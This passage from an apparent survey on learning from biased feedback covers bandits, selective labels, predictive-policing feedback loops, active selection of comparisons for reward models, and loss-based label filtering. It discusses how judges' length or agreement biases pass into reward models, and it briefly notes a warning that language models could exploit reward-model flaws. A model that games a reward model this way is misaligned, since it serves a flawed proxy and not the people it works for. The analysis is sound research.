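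With moderators who are right 30% of the time, spreading labels evenly misjudges about 97 groups. Dropping groups early misjudges about 78 after three labels and nearly all of the others after further labels, so both methods fail almost completely. A learner that stopped after three labels in every group would do better, but only because it had too few labels to learn the moderators' usual answer, which is wrong.

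Stopping early therefore amplifies minority errors, which a supervisor makes on less than half of the labels for a kind of case. Collecting more labels corrects these errors but entrenches majority errors, and the site can't tell from the labels alone which kind it is dealing with.

UCB1 wouldn't drop a group after three labels. In round 1,000, its bonus for such a group is 2.1, more than the highest possible average, so UCB1 would soon sample the group again. The risk of abandoning an option too early is greatest with greedy rules and with rules that permanently eliminate options on little evidence.

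### Records that exist only where someone looked

Often an earlier decision determines which cases get labels. A lender learns whether someone will repay only by making the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will reoffend only if a judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of such selective labels in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers had long known the problem as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Training only on the available labels can badly mislead a learner. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone the model accepts turns out well. Retraining on those people alone pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data include no outcomes for the people it rejected.

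*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how such records can also determine where the next ones come from. Its model city has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B.

1. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the district it stands for and puts the ball back.
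2. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

The officer discovers crime at the district's true rate, so every record is correct. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each color, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, patrols should go to B 52.4% of the time, but in the urn model every patrol eventually goes there. This happens because B's share of new balls is always slightly larger than its share of the urn, so each addition tends to make the next patrol to B more likely. When B has half the balls, it gets 52.4% of new ones on average, and when it has 90%, it gets 90.8%.

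Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they dampen the effect. If reports match the true rates and count as much as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct share. The error is larger when the areas differ more in crime. For two areas of Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. The urn sent all patrols to the first area when it used discoveries alone. With reports included, the formula gives that area about 60%.

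Their correction discards a larger share of records from more heavily patrolled districts. If 90% of patrols go to B, it drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in A. New balls for A then arrive at a rate of 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 and new balls for B at 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1, which gives the correct ratio of 10 to 11. Like importance weighting, this corrects for uneven patrols, but it deletes records instead of giving them less weight. In this example, it deletes 83% of the discoveries. In simulations, the correction also worked when applied to the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing system, without changing the system itself, though the predictions remained noisy.

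Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if recorded crime doesn't match true crime. Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, at 10%, but officers in B also record trivial incidents, which raises B's recorded rate to 15%. The urn model would send every patrol to B without the correction and 60% with it, when the right share is 50%. The correction stops the model from amplifying the error in the officers' records but doesn't remove the error itself.

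### Limited corruption and lasting bias

Feedback can also be wrong because someone tampers with it, as in click fraud or fake reviews. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures corruption in each round by the largest change an adversary makes to any option's reward. The total over all rounds cannot exceed a budget *C*.

An adversary with even a small budget for changing labels can make a standard algorithm fail. Active arm elimination samples the options in turn and permanently drops any option whose average falls clearly below another's. It starts dropping options after on the order of log *T* labels, where *T* is the total number of rounds. An adversary who changes those few labels can make it drop the best option. The algorithm never samples that option again, so its regret grows linearly with *T*.

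Lykouris and colleagues prevent this by running several copies of the elimination algorithm at different speeds. A copy that the learner uses in 1% of rounds encounters, on average, 1% of the corruption. It takes longer to eliminate an option but is less likely to be wrong, and when it eliminates one, the faster copies drop it too. Regret then grows in proportion to *C*, apart from logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need *C* as an input. They also prove that an algorithm cannot do substantially better if its regret is logarithmic when there is no corruption.

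A fixed corruption budget describes occasional mistakes reasonably well. A total corruption of *C* can shift the average of an option's *n* labels by at most *C*/*n*, which shrinks as labels accumulate. But if moderators overrate every spam comment by 0.2, the average for spam stays 0.2 too high no matter how many labels are collected.

Suppose threats have a true average severity of 0.6 and spam 0.5, but moderators score spam at 0.7. UCB1 will settle on spam and lose about 0.1 per round, or roughly 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The total corruption is 2,000, so a guarantee that regret is proportional to corruption offers no protection. Further exploration only strengthens the evidence that spam is the better choice. The site would make the same choice if it labeled comments at random and then picked the category with the highest average, so the error is inherited from the moderators' scores.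 If moderators overrated spam by only 0.05, the bias would do no harm, because threats would still score highest.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a biased agent using Thompson sampling has a positive probability of locking into a worse option, so its expected regret grows linearly. In a simulation, the biased agent's regret after 1,000 steps was 17 times that of an otherwise identical agent without the bias.

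Collecting scores from more sources can reduce bias only if the sources have different biases. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that pooling *M* sources reduces the variance by a factor of *M* but may leave a shared bias unchanged. A source can also improve without becoming reliable. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) models a cheap judge that gets better with use but can keep a bias that differs between options.

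Several recent papers prove versions of the two-worlds argument for bandits. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that uses a language model to score transcripts in order to find the best of several customer service systems. The model may overrate some systems, for example because their answers are long. Any procedure that relies on these scores alone is wrong at least half the time in at least one of two worlds with identical scores, however many scores it collects. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) proves a related impossibility result for algorithms that use past data without a known limit on its bias.

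Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study evaluators who are reliable in most contexts but biased in some. Suppose that on one topic only three of ten evaluators are honest, and that three prefer option A while seven prefer option B. The honest ones may be the three who chose A, or they may be three of the seven who chose B. The scores are the same in both cases, so medians and other robust averages can't tell them apart. Any algorithm without outside evidence therefore has linear regret in one of the two cases. (The printed proof gives the biased evaluators the same scores in both cases, which would make the cases distinguishable. Letting those scores differ between cases, as in this example, repairs the proof.)

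Ghasemi and Crowley propose checking a random share of rounds against the truth and using these audits to learn when to trust each evaluator. In their simulations this worked even when 80% of evaluators were adversarial, while taking the median score did worse than averaging the scores. But rare contexts take a long time to audit. If the site audits 1% of rounds and the biased topic makes up 2% of them, it audits that topic only about once every 5,000 rounds.

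### What exploration and weighting cost

Forced exploration, in which the algorithm keeps sampling options that look bad, directly addresses the hot stove effect. With ten categories and ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy rule picks each one at random in 1% of rounds. If it abandons a category after three labels, random picks will bring the total to 21 after about 1,800 more rounds. The 18 extra labels reduce the chance of a wrong majority from 21.6% to 2.6% if moderators are right 70% of the time, but raise it from 78.4% to 97.4% if they are right 30% of the time.

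Exploration also uses up moderators' time. If a random category is on average 0.2 worse than the best one, exploring in 10% of rounds loses an average of 0.02 per round for as long as the system runs. Shrinking ε over time reduces this loss but delays the correction.

Random picks also make inverse-probability weighting possible, since the site knows how likely each choice was. The weights remove the bias in an option's average but can greatly increase its variance. In Nie and colleagues' short ε-greedy experiments, the weighted averages had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the ordinary, biased averages. Reserving half the samples for estimation also removed the bias, with 1.2 to 1.35 times the error of the ordinary averages. A method that modeled the selection process reduced both bias and error, but it requires knowing the selection rule and adding random noise to its choices.

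The weights aren't available for UCB1. As Wang and colleagues point out, it is deterministic, so the option it picks has a probability of 1 and every other option has a probability of 0. Some systems cap very large weights, which reduces the variance but lets some of the bias back in. *PinSieve* (2026), a content review system in which people check only a random sample of the items that software passes automatically, caps them when it estimates how many violations the software misses.

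If the supervisor is wrong, the weighted average approaches the supervisor's biased average, just as in active learning. Ao and colleagues therefore apply the weights to the difference between the language model's scores and those of human experts, whose judgments they treat as correct on average. They estimate each system's quality as

average of *F* + average of (*A*/π)(*Y* − *F*)

where *F* is the model's score, *A* is 1 if an expert reviews the case and 0 otherwise, π is the chance of a review, and *Y* is the expert's score. Suppose the model gives 100 transcripts an average score of 0.7, and each has a 10% chance of review. If experts review ten and score them 0.2 lower on average, each difference counts ten times, so the correction is −0.2 and the estimate is 0.5. Simply averaging the expert scores could give the wrong answer if the company mostly sends experts the transcripts that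 the model finds doubtful.

Every case must have some minimum chance of expert review, and setting that minimum low weakens the guarantee. The bound on the number of evaluations grows with ¼ + 1/π²_min, which is 80 times as large at a minimum of 10% as when experts review everything. At the prices Ao and colleagues mention, a cent per model score and 20 cents per expert review, reviewing 10% of cases makes each evaluation only seven times cheaper, so full review would cost less by this worst-case bound. The method did much better in practice. On a support-ticket classification task, it chose the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of expert review by 90%.

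Correcting for a known bias can cause similar problems. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies hiring committees that favor people like themselves. Each group of candidates is an option, and the more often the committee hires from a group, the higher it rates that group's members. In the simplest version, a group's average rating is its true value times its share of the committee. Suppose two groups have true values of 0.4 and 0.6 and one committee member each. Their ratings are then 0.2 and 0.3, correctly ordered. After one hire from the weaker group joins the committee, the ratings are 0.27 and 0.2, and the weaker group looks better. UCB can keep hiring from that group and has linear regret.

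A committee that knew the exact bias could correct for it by dividing each rating by the group's share, but for a group with a 5% share, this would multiply the rating by 20 and its variance by 400. Faw and colleagues show that it is better to hire from the groups in turn and eliminate one only when the evidence is strong. Taking turns keeps the shares nearly equal, so the bias affects each group about equally and the ranking stays correct. This method does not require knowing the bias and achieves logarithmic regret in long enough runs. Its regret is still higher than in an ordinary bandit problem by a factor that depends on the number of groups, and no algorithm can avoid this, even one that knows the bias. Taking turns would not help if the committee underrated one group regardless of how many of its members it had hired.

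## Choosing which answers to compare for a reward model

The bandit algorithms in the last section receive a score for each option, but preference training usually relies on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these choices, and further training then pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges favor long answers, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the language model learns to write them.

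### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden reward *r* and assumes that the judge picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, the judge picks each half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A popular shortcut,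 direct preference optimization (DPO), applies the same formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model.

The formula allows for random error, since it assumes judges will be inconsistent when two answers are close. It has no term for systematic error, so anything that consistently sways the judges becomes part of the reward.

Most methods estimate where the reward model is unsure and use that to choose the next comparisons. A common way to estimate this is with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that start from different random values or train on different samples of the labels. More labels should help where the models' predictions differ.

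### Four replies to a complaint

Suppose a reader complains that a news site deleted a comment, and a language model drafts four replies. The judges score the replies for quality, but they also unknowingly add one point for every 100 words.

| Reply | Quality | Words | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 250 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 500 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |

The correct order is A, B, C, D, but the judges' scores put C first, then B, A and D. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose C over A 88% of the time. Given a random pair of the four replies, they choose the worse one 40% of the time.

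**Disagreement.** *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses a common measure of disagreement, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the ensemble that favors the first answer. Suppose that in every comparison so far the better answer was also the longer one. Then a reward model that scores quality, one that scores length and one that adds the two all fit the labels equally well. All three rank D last, so they don't disagree on pairs with D. On any pair from A, B and C they split two to one, for a disagreement of 2/9. These pairs separate quality from length, so they would be the best ones to ask unbiased judges about, but these judges choose the worse answer in them 77% of the time. Once all three models have learned to reward length, they agree, and the rule selects pairs from other prompts.

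**Optimal experimental design** chooses the comparisons that would determine the feature weights most precisely. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes how D-optimal design shrinks the whole region of plausible weights, while G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any single comparison. Before any labels arrive, the D-optimal choice is any two of comparisons A, C and D, so at least one of them involves the 500-word reply. The design accurately estimates the effect of length, which in this case is the judges' bias.

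**Optimistic dueling bandits.** A dueling bandit learns from comparisons instead of scores. Many of its selection rules look for the best answer by comparing answers that could plausibly have the highest rewards. When the reward model has learned the length bonus, these rules compare C with B. The judges choose C 82% of the time, and A, the best reply, is never compared with anything. Comparing two long replies also provides little evidence about whether short ones are better.

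**Large predicted gaps.** A rule that selects the largest predicted gap pairs C with D. The judges correctly choose C, the better answer, more than 99% of the time. But C is only one point higher in quality, and it is 450 words longer. If training starts with both weights at zero and uses only this comparison, the reward model will give 100 words 4.5 times as much weight as one point of quality. The judges give them equal weight. Labels for random pairs would eventually bring the ratio down to one, so this rule can amplify a bias even when every label it collects is correct.

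The other rules collect more wrong labels here, but they don't necessarily amplify the judges' bias. The judges' answer to a given pair doesn't depend on why the site selected it. If the reward model can represent quality and length separately, and the selected pairs vary enough in both, its weights will approach the judges' own under any of these rules. Selection then affects how quickly the model learns the bias. Amplification is more likely when labels are few or when quality and length rise together in most of the selected pairs.

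The same applies to judges who favor replies that agree with the reader. Accurate and agreeable replies conflict only on complaints where the reader is wrong. An ensemble that can't yet distinguish accuracy from agreement splits on those complaints and sends them to the judges, who choose the agreeable reply.

### Clips and convincing mistakes

Selection by disagreement dates back to at least 1992, when Seung and colleagues introduced query by committee. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought preference training to large neural networks. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. They usually used three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They also assumed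 that the judge answered at random 10% of the time.

In the main experiments, Christiano and colleagues had contractors judge the clips and measured final performance by each task's built-in score, which didn't depend on the contractors. To compare selection by disagreement with random selection, they instead used a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher built-in score. Selection by disagreement did worse than random selection in some tasks, and label errors can't explain this because the simulated judge made none. They called selection by disagreement a crude approximation and suggested estimating how much each answer would help the learner instead.

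In a few tasks, people's departures from the official score helped. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned better from their labels than from the simulated judge's. In a racing game, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, which gave the learner more guidance than the score did. On most of the Atari games, human labels were about as useful as simulated ones or slightly less useful. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be partly because contractors worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation.

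The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When all of them came from the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Its reward model had not been trained on any comparisons of this later style of play.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had judges mark each step of a solution to a math problem as correct, incorrect or neutral, instead of comparing two solutions. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favored "convincing" wrong ones, which the current reward model scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. The reward model has almost certainly misjudged at least one step of such a solution. Knowing that the final answer is wrong also helps to check the judges, because a judge who marks every step as correct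 has probably missed a mistake.

Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels from people for 75,000 solutions, chosen partly by favoring convincing wrong answers. Repeating the labeling with randomly selected solutions was too expensive, so they measured the benefit of selection in a smaller experiment, with labels from a large reward model. A selector trained on one solution per problem scored 1,000 more solutions to each problem. Of those it selected, 80% were the most convincing wrong solutions, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 solutions, and a program checked the final answer without using the labeling model. The researchers compared the slopes of lines fitted to the results with and without selection, and estimated that selection made labeling 2.6 times as efficient. This estimate applies to labels from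 a model, and nobody measured the gain for labels from people.

The selector in that experiment was not trained on the new labels. When Lightman and colleagues tried retraining it between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help. But the gain they measured came from a single round of selection, whereas in most active learning the labels from one round guide the choices in the next.

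### Clear contrasts beat close contests

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest recent comparison of selection rules. Thirty language models, from very small to very large, answered each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble estimated a reward and an uncertainty for each answer, and a selection rule picked two for the judge. The judge, the language model Qwen 3 235B, scored answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trained on the new labels.

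Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the judge's average scores for the chosen and rejected answers, followed by two improvements over the starting model. The first is an average over four language model benchmarks, and the second is on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

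| Rule | What it looks for | Chosen / rejected | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | 4.52 / 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | 3.67 / 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | two answers that may be the best | 4.86 / 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | the best answer and its closest rival | 4.86 / 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | a likely best and a likely worst answer | 4.75 / 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
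| DeltaUCB | the largest gap that is plausible | 4.71 / 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB, the two dueling-bandit rules that look for the best answers, did worse than random selection on both measures. They found excellent answers, but the rejected answers were nearly as good, so the comparisons were not very informative. InfoMax, a dueling-bandit rule that only tries to reduce uncertainty, did worse than random selection for language models but no worse for reward models. It tended to choose answers from smaller, older models, whose quality was hardest to predict. Only DRTS and DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues designed to find pairs of answers with large gaps in quality, clearly beat random selection for language models. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they produced better language models than random selection did with 60,000.

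The improvement in reward models is less certain. In five repeated runs, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 for random selection in the table.

The benchmarks differ in how much their results depend on the judge. On GSM8K, which consists of math problems with known answers, random selection gained 0.024, while the two large-gap rules gained an average of 0.057 and 0.058 in the repeated runs. But more than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the better of two answers. If that model and the labeling judge both rate long answers higher, a selection rule that passes on this bias will score well there.

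The labeling judge was fallible, agreeing with people on 62.7% of the AlpacaEval comparisons that Melikidze and colleagues used to check it. They also tried a specialized reward model as the judge. It scored higher than Qwen on RewardBench 2, but its labels produced much worse language models, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee useful labels.

One baseline used no judge and always treated an answer from a large Qwen model as better than one from a small Qwen model. It produced the best language model (+0.137) but the worst reward model (+0.100). Apparently, a crude assumption about which answer is better can work well for DPO when the contrast is large, even if it doesn't teach a reward model to judge other answers.

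Melikidze and colleagues warn that their method may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges, and that stronger reward models could make it easier for a language model to exploit their flaws. They did not compare judges with known biases, so their work does not show that this amplification happens. The four replies show one way it could. A length bonus makes long answers look better and short ones look worse, and a gap rule picks the answers with the most extreme predicted scores, so it can favor the longest and shortest answers.

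### The case for near ties

Zhao and Jun recommend almost the opposite. They start with a fixed set of answer pairs and want to predict the winner of each one. If the reward model estimates a lead of 2 for one answer, give or take 1.5, the winner is already clear and another label would be wasted. If it estimates a lead of 0.2, give or take 0.6, the winner is still in doubt. Their rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

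*D* − |estimated lead|

where *D* is the margin of error. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.4, so the second gets the label. A G-optimal rule would choose the first, because its margin of error is larger.

In an example from the paper, each of *d* pairs depends on its own feature, and the true lead is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. A rule that reduces all margins of error evenly needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, because it keeps selecting the easy pairs until the hard one is settled. The new rule needs about *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

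This guarantee is instance-dependent, meaning the number of labels depends on how close the actual pairs are. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun prove the instance-dependent bound for a more elaborate version of their method, and show that its main term is close to the best possible if no lead is too large.

The proofs treat the judges' majority preference as the correct answer. For replies A and B, the judges' scores favor B by only 0.5, although A is better by a full point. The rule would collect many labels for this pair because the scores are close, and would then choose B. The judges' scores determine which pairs are near ties, so a length bonus also changes how many labels each pair gets.

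The experiments used human labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Averaged over 50 runs, the simpler version of the method predicted held-out labels better than five alternatives, including random selection. But the held-out labels came from the same dataset, so this test was not independent of the annotators' biases. In a second, more independent test, the trained reward models chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models scored the choices. The new method scored higher on average, though some differences were within the margin of error.

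The two sets of results conflict less than the advice suggests. Zhao and Jun test whether a reward model can rank all pairs, including close ones. Melikidze and colleagues get their clearest gains when they train a language model with DPO, for which a good answer paired with a bad one gives a less noisy training signal than two good answers. Their pool also contained very good and very bad answers. DRTS did much worse when they limited the pool to answers from the 15 largest models, but it worked nearly as well with the five largest and five smallest as with all 30.

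### Choosing prompts before answers

A site can also save labels by choosing which prompts to compare answers for. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each prompt by how strongly a reward model distinguishes between answers to it. The method generates several answers, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compute the probability *p* that each one beats each other one, and averages (*p* − ½)² over all the pairs. This preference variance is zero if the reward model rates the answers equally, and at most 0.25. The paper proves that the size of a DPO update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so a prompt with low variance can change the model only a little. The bound doesn't guarantee that a prompt with high variance will change the model much, or that the change will be right.

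A length bonus can easily distort this measure. The four replies to the complaint have a preference variance of 0.16 by the judges' scores. Three replies of identical quality with 100, 300 and 500 words would have a variance of 0.17 from the length bonus alone, so the rule would rank their prompt higher even though there is nothing to learn from it except the bias.

In the main experiments, one reward model both chose the prompts and labeled the answers. The final tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, used other language models as judges, though these could favor the same kinds of answers as the labeler. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance generally gave better results than training on a random half, by between 0.2 and 3.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval's length-corrected measure. Because that measure corrects for length, longer answers alone are less likely to explain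 the gain.

Another experiment used existing labels from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a 37.0% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues explain that UltraFeedback's scores come from a language-model judge. The experiment also didn't test a random 10% of the prompts as a control, so the result may be partly due to training on less data.

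*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide which prompts the judge sees. Each member votes for the best of 20 answers. If the votes are divided, the judge compares two of the answers; otherwise, the ensemble supplies a pseudo-label. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the judge's, so that it doesn't learn from its own guesses.

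In these experiments, the same reward model served as the judge and measured the main win rate, so the win rate could not reveal the judge's errors. By this measure, the method did better than sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with the method scored 15.3% after 31,500 judgments, compared with 14.2% for the closest competing method after 45,300. For a small Llama model, the best methods' results were too close to tell apart.

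Those Llama results also show that a judge's preference for longer answers can change which method ranks first. A rival method had a higher raw win rate than AERO, 11.9% against 11.0%, but its answers were about 9% longer. After AlpacaEval's length correction, AERO led by 11.7% to 11.1%.

If the judge favors long answers, the ensemble members will eventually agree that longer is better. Prompts they agree on are then no longer sent to the judge, and pseudo-labels pass the preference on to the language model. Switching to a better judge at that point would not directly correct those labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that prompts or answers with high disagreement may be longer, so a fair test of this kind of selection has to control for length.

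Selection doesn't always help, even by the judge's own standard. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a selection rule called active preference learning (APL) on answers that a language model generated during training. With a small Qwen model, APL had no statistically significant advantage over random selection, and random selection remained competitive when the judge was a version of GPT-5. The paper suggests that the current model's answers already suit training so well that choosing among them adds little. All the judges were models, and in the harmlessness experiments, the win rates based on their judgments didn't match the results of separate capability tests, so a model's win rate could rise while the model got worse.

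### Matching comparisons to annotators

A site can choose both which answers to compare and who compares them, as it can with comments and moderators. Liu, Shi and Sun proposed a method for doing this in 2024. Zhao and Jun describe it as D-optimal design combined with a model of each labeler's expertise.

One simple way to represent expertise is to multiply the difference in rewards by a number β before putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The larger β is, the more consistently the annotator picks the answer with the higher reward. The information that one comparison gives about the reward weights is then proportional to β²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the annotator picks the higher-reward answer. If the rewards differ by 0.2, an expert with β = 2 provides almost four times as much information as a novice with β = 1. If they differ by 3, the expert provides less than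 a quarter as much. The expert then almost always chooses the same answer, which shows which one is better but not by how much, while the novice's occasional mistakes help to reveal the size of the gap. Under this model, experts should therefore get the close comparisons.

But β measures consistency with the fitted rewards, which may be wrong. Suppose two of three annotators add a point per 100 words and the third judges only quality. The first two choose reply C over the better reply, A, 88% of the time, and the third chooses A 88% of the time. The fitted rewards follow the majority, so the third annotator appears unreliable and gets fewer comparisons. If all three annotators share the work equally, their labels for this pair put C ahead of A by about 0.5 points. If the third labels none of the comparisons, C leads by 2 points.

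## Curricula that prefer easy or confident examples

In the last example, the fitted rewards followed the majority and made the one accurate annotator look unreliable. A curriculum can similarly make an accurate label look wrong. Many curricula train a classifier first, or only, on examples whose recorded labels it already predicts well, and treat the rest as too hard for now or probably mislabeled. Since the moderators have already labeled every comment, the selection rule determines which of their labels the classifier learns from.

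### A threshold on the loss

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, turned this idea into an objective. Let *w* be the classifier's parameters and ℓ*ᵢ*(*w*) its loss on example *i*, which is small when the classifier gives the recorded label a high probability. Each example also has a switch *vᵢ*, set to 1 to use the example and 0 to leave it out. Self-paced learning chooses the parameters and the switches together to minimize

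*r*(*w*) + Σ *vᵢ* ℓ*ᵢ*(*w*) − (1/*K*) Σ *vᵢ*

where *r*(*w*) discourages complicated classifiers and *K* sets the pace. To find the best switches, hold *w* fixed. Example *i* then contributes

*vᵢ* · (ℓ*ᵢ*(*w*) − 1/*K*)

The bracket is negative if the loss is below 1/*K* and positive if it is above, so the objective is smallest when the classifier uses exactly the examples whose loss is below 1/*K*.

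The algorithm alternates between setting the switches and refitting the classifier, and it divides *K* by 1.3 in each round, which raises the threshold. Suppose the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the recorded label, and *K* starts at 2. The threshold is then 0.5, which admits labels with a probability above 61%. Eight rounds later it is about 4.1, which admits labels with a probability above 2%.

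Kumar and colleagues wanted to keep training from settling on a poor solution, not to detect wrong labels. They assumed the recorded labels were correct, and their algorithm eventually uses all the data. In one of their tests, on DNA sequences that bind to five proteins, the average error for one protein fell from 35.4% to 30.8%, while the errors for the other four changed by less than a percentage point. Later methods adapted the threshold to filter out mistakes, so that the examples with the highest loss are never used.

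### Which labels the filter removes

Suppose the moderators label 100 very similar abusive comments and mislabel 20 of them at random. Early in training, the classifier has learned only what the comments have in common, and it gives each one an 80% chance of being abusive. The correct labels have a loss of 0.22 and the wrong ones a loss of 1.61. Removing every example with a loss above 1 therefore removes exactly the 20 mislabeled comments.

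Filtering out high-loss examples removes wrong labels only for a while, because a large neural network can eventually memorize them, and its loss on them then falls too. But networks tend to fit the common pattern before the exceptions, so a filter applied early in training can use the difference in loss between correct and wrong labels.

If the moderators mislabel 80 of the 100 comments because they don't know an insult, the 20 correct labels have the higher losses, and the filter removes them, leaving only incorrect ones. Small-loss selection in effect takes a majority vote among similar comments, so it removes errors only when they are in the minority.

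The filter can also remove correct labels that no moderator disputes. Suppose 1,000 comments use polite language, and 40 of them are threats, such as "drive safely tonight, I know your route". The moderators mislabel a random 5% of the comments, marking 48 acceptable comments as abusive and 2 threats as acceptable. Of the 86 "abusive" labels, 38 are correct.

Early on, the classifier has learned only that polite comments are usually acceptable, and it gives all of them an 8.6% chance of being abusive. Each "abusive" label then has a loss of 2.45 and each "acceptable" label a loss of 0.09. A loss threshold of 1 removes all 86 "abusive" labels, including the 38 on real threats. The share of correct labels rises from 95% to 99.8%, but the classifier will classify every polite threat as acceptable. A filter that removes only 5% of the labels, to match the known error rate, would still remove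 about 22 of the 38 correctly labeled threats if it broke ties at random.

A flexible classifier trained on all 1,000 labels could have learned to recognize the threats, because the moderators label 95% of them correctly and the ones they mislabel have no wording in common. The selection rule causes the extra error, so this is a case of amplification.

### Co-teaching and MentorNet

A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its early mistakes. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this cycle by training two networks side by side. For each small batch of examples, each network picks those on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The share that each network keeps after *T* passes through the data is

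*R*(*T*) = 1 − τ · min(*T*/10, 1)

where τ is the error rate, which the experimenters knew. With 45% of labels wrong, both networks start with everything and keep 55% from the tenth pass onward.

The main rival was Jiang, Zhou and colleagues' *MentorNet* (2017), in which a separate network sets the weight of each example. In its predefined form, the weight is 1 up to a loss of λ₁ and falls in a straight line to 0 at λ₁ + λ₂. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.5. This weighting has the same effect as capping each example's contribution to the total loss at 2. In another form, the network learns how to weight examples from a small set whose labels someone has marked as right or wrong. Han and colleagues tested a self-paced form, which does not use such a set.

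They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, using two kinds of simulated error. Symmetric errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Pair errors give all mislabeled images from one class the same wrong label, as if annotators confused similar things. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

| Errors in training labels | Ordinary training | Self-paced MentorNet | Co-teaching |
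|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Pair, 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

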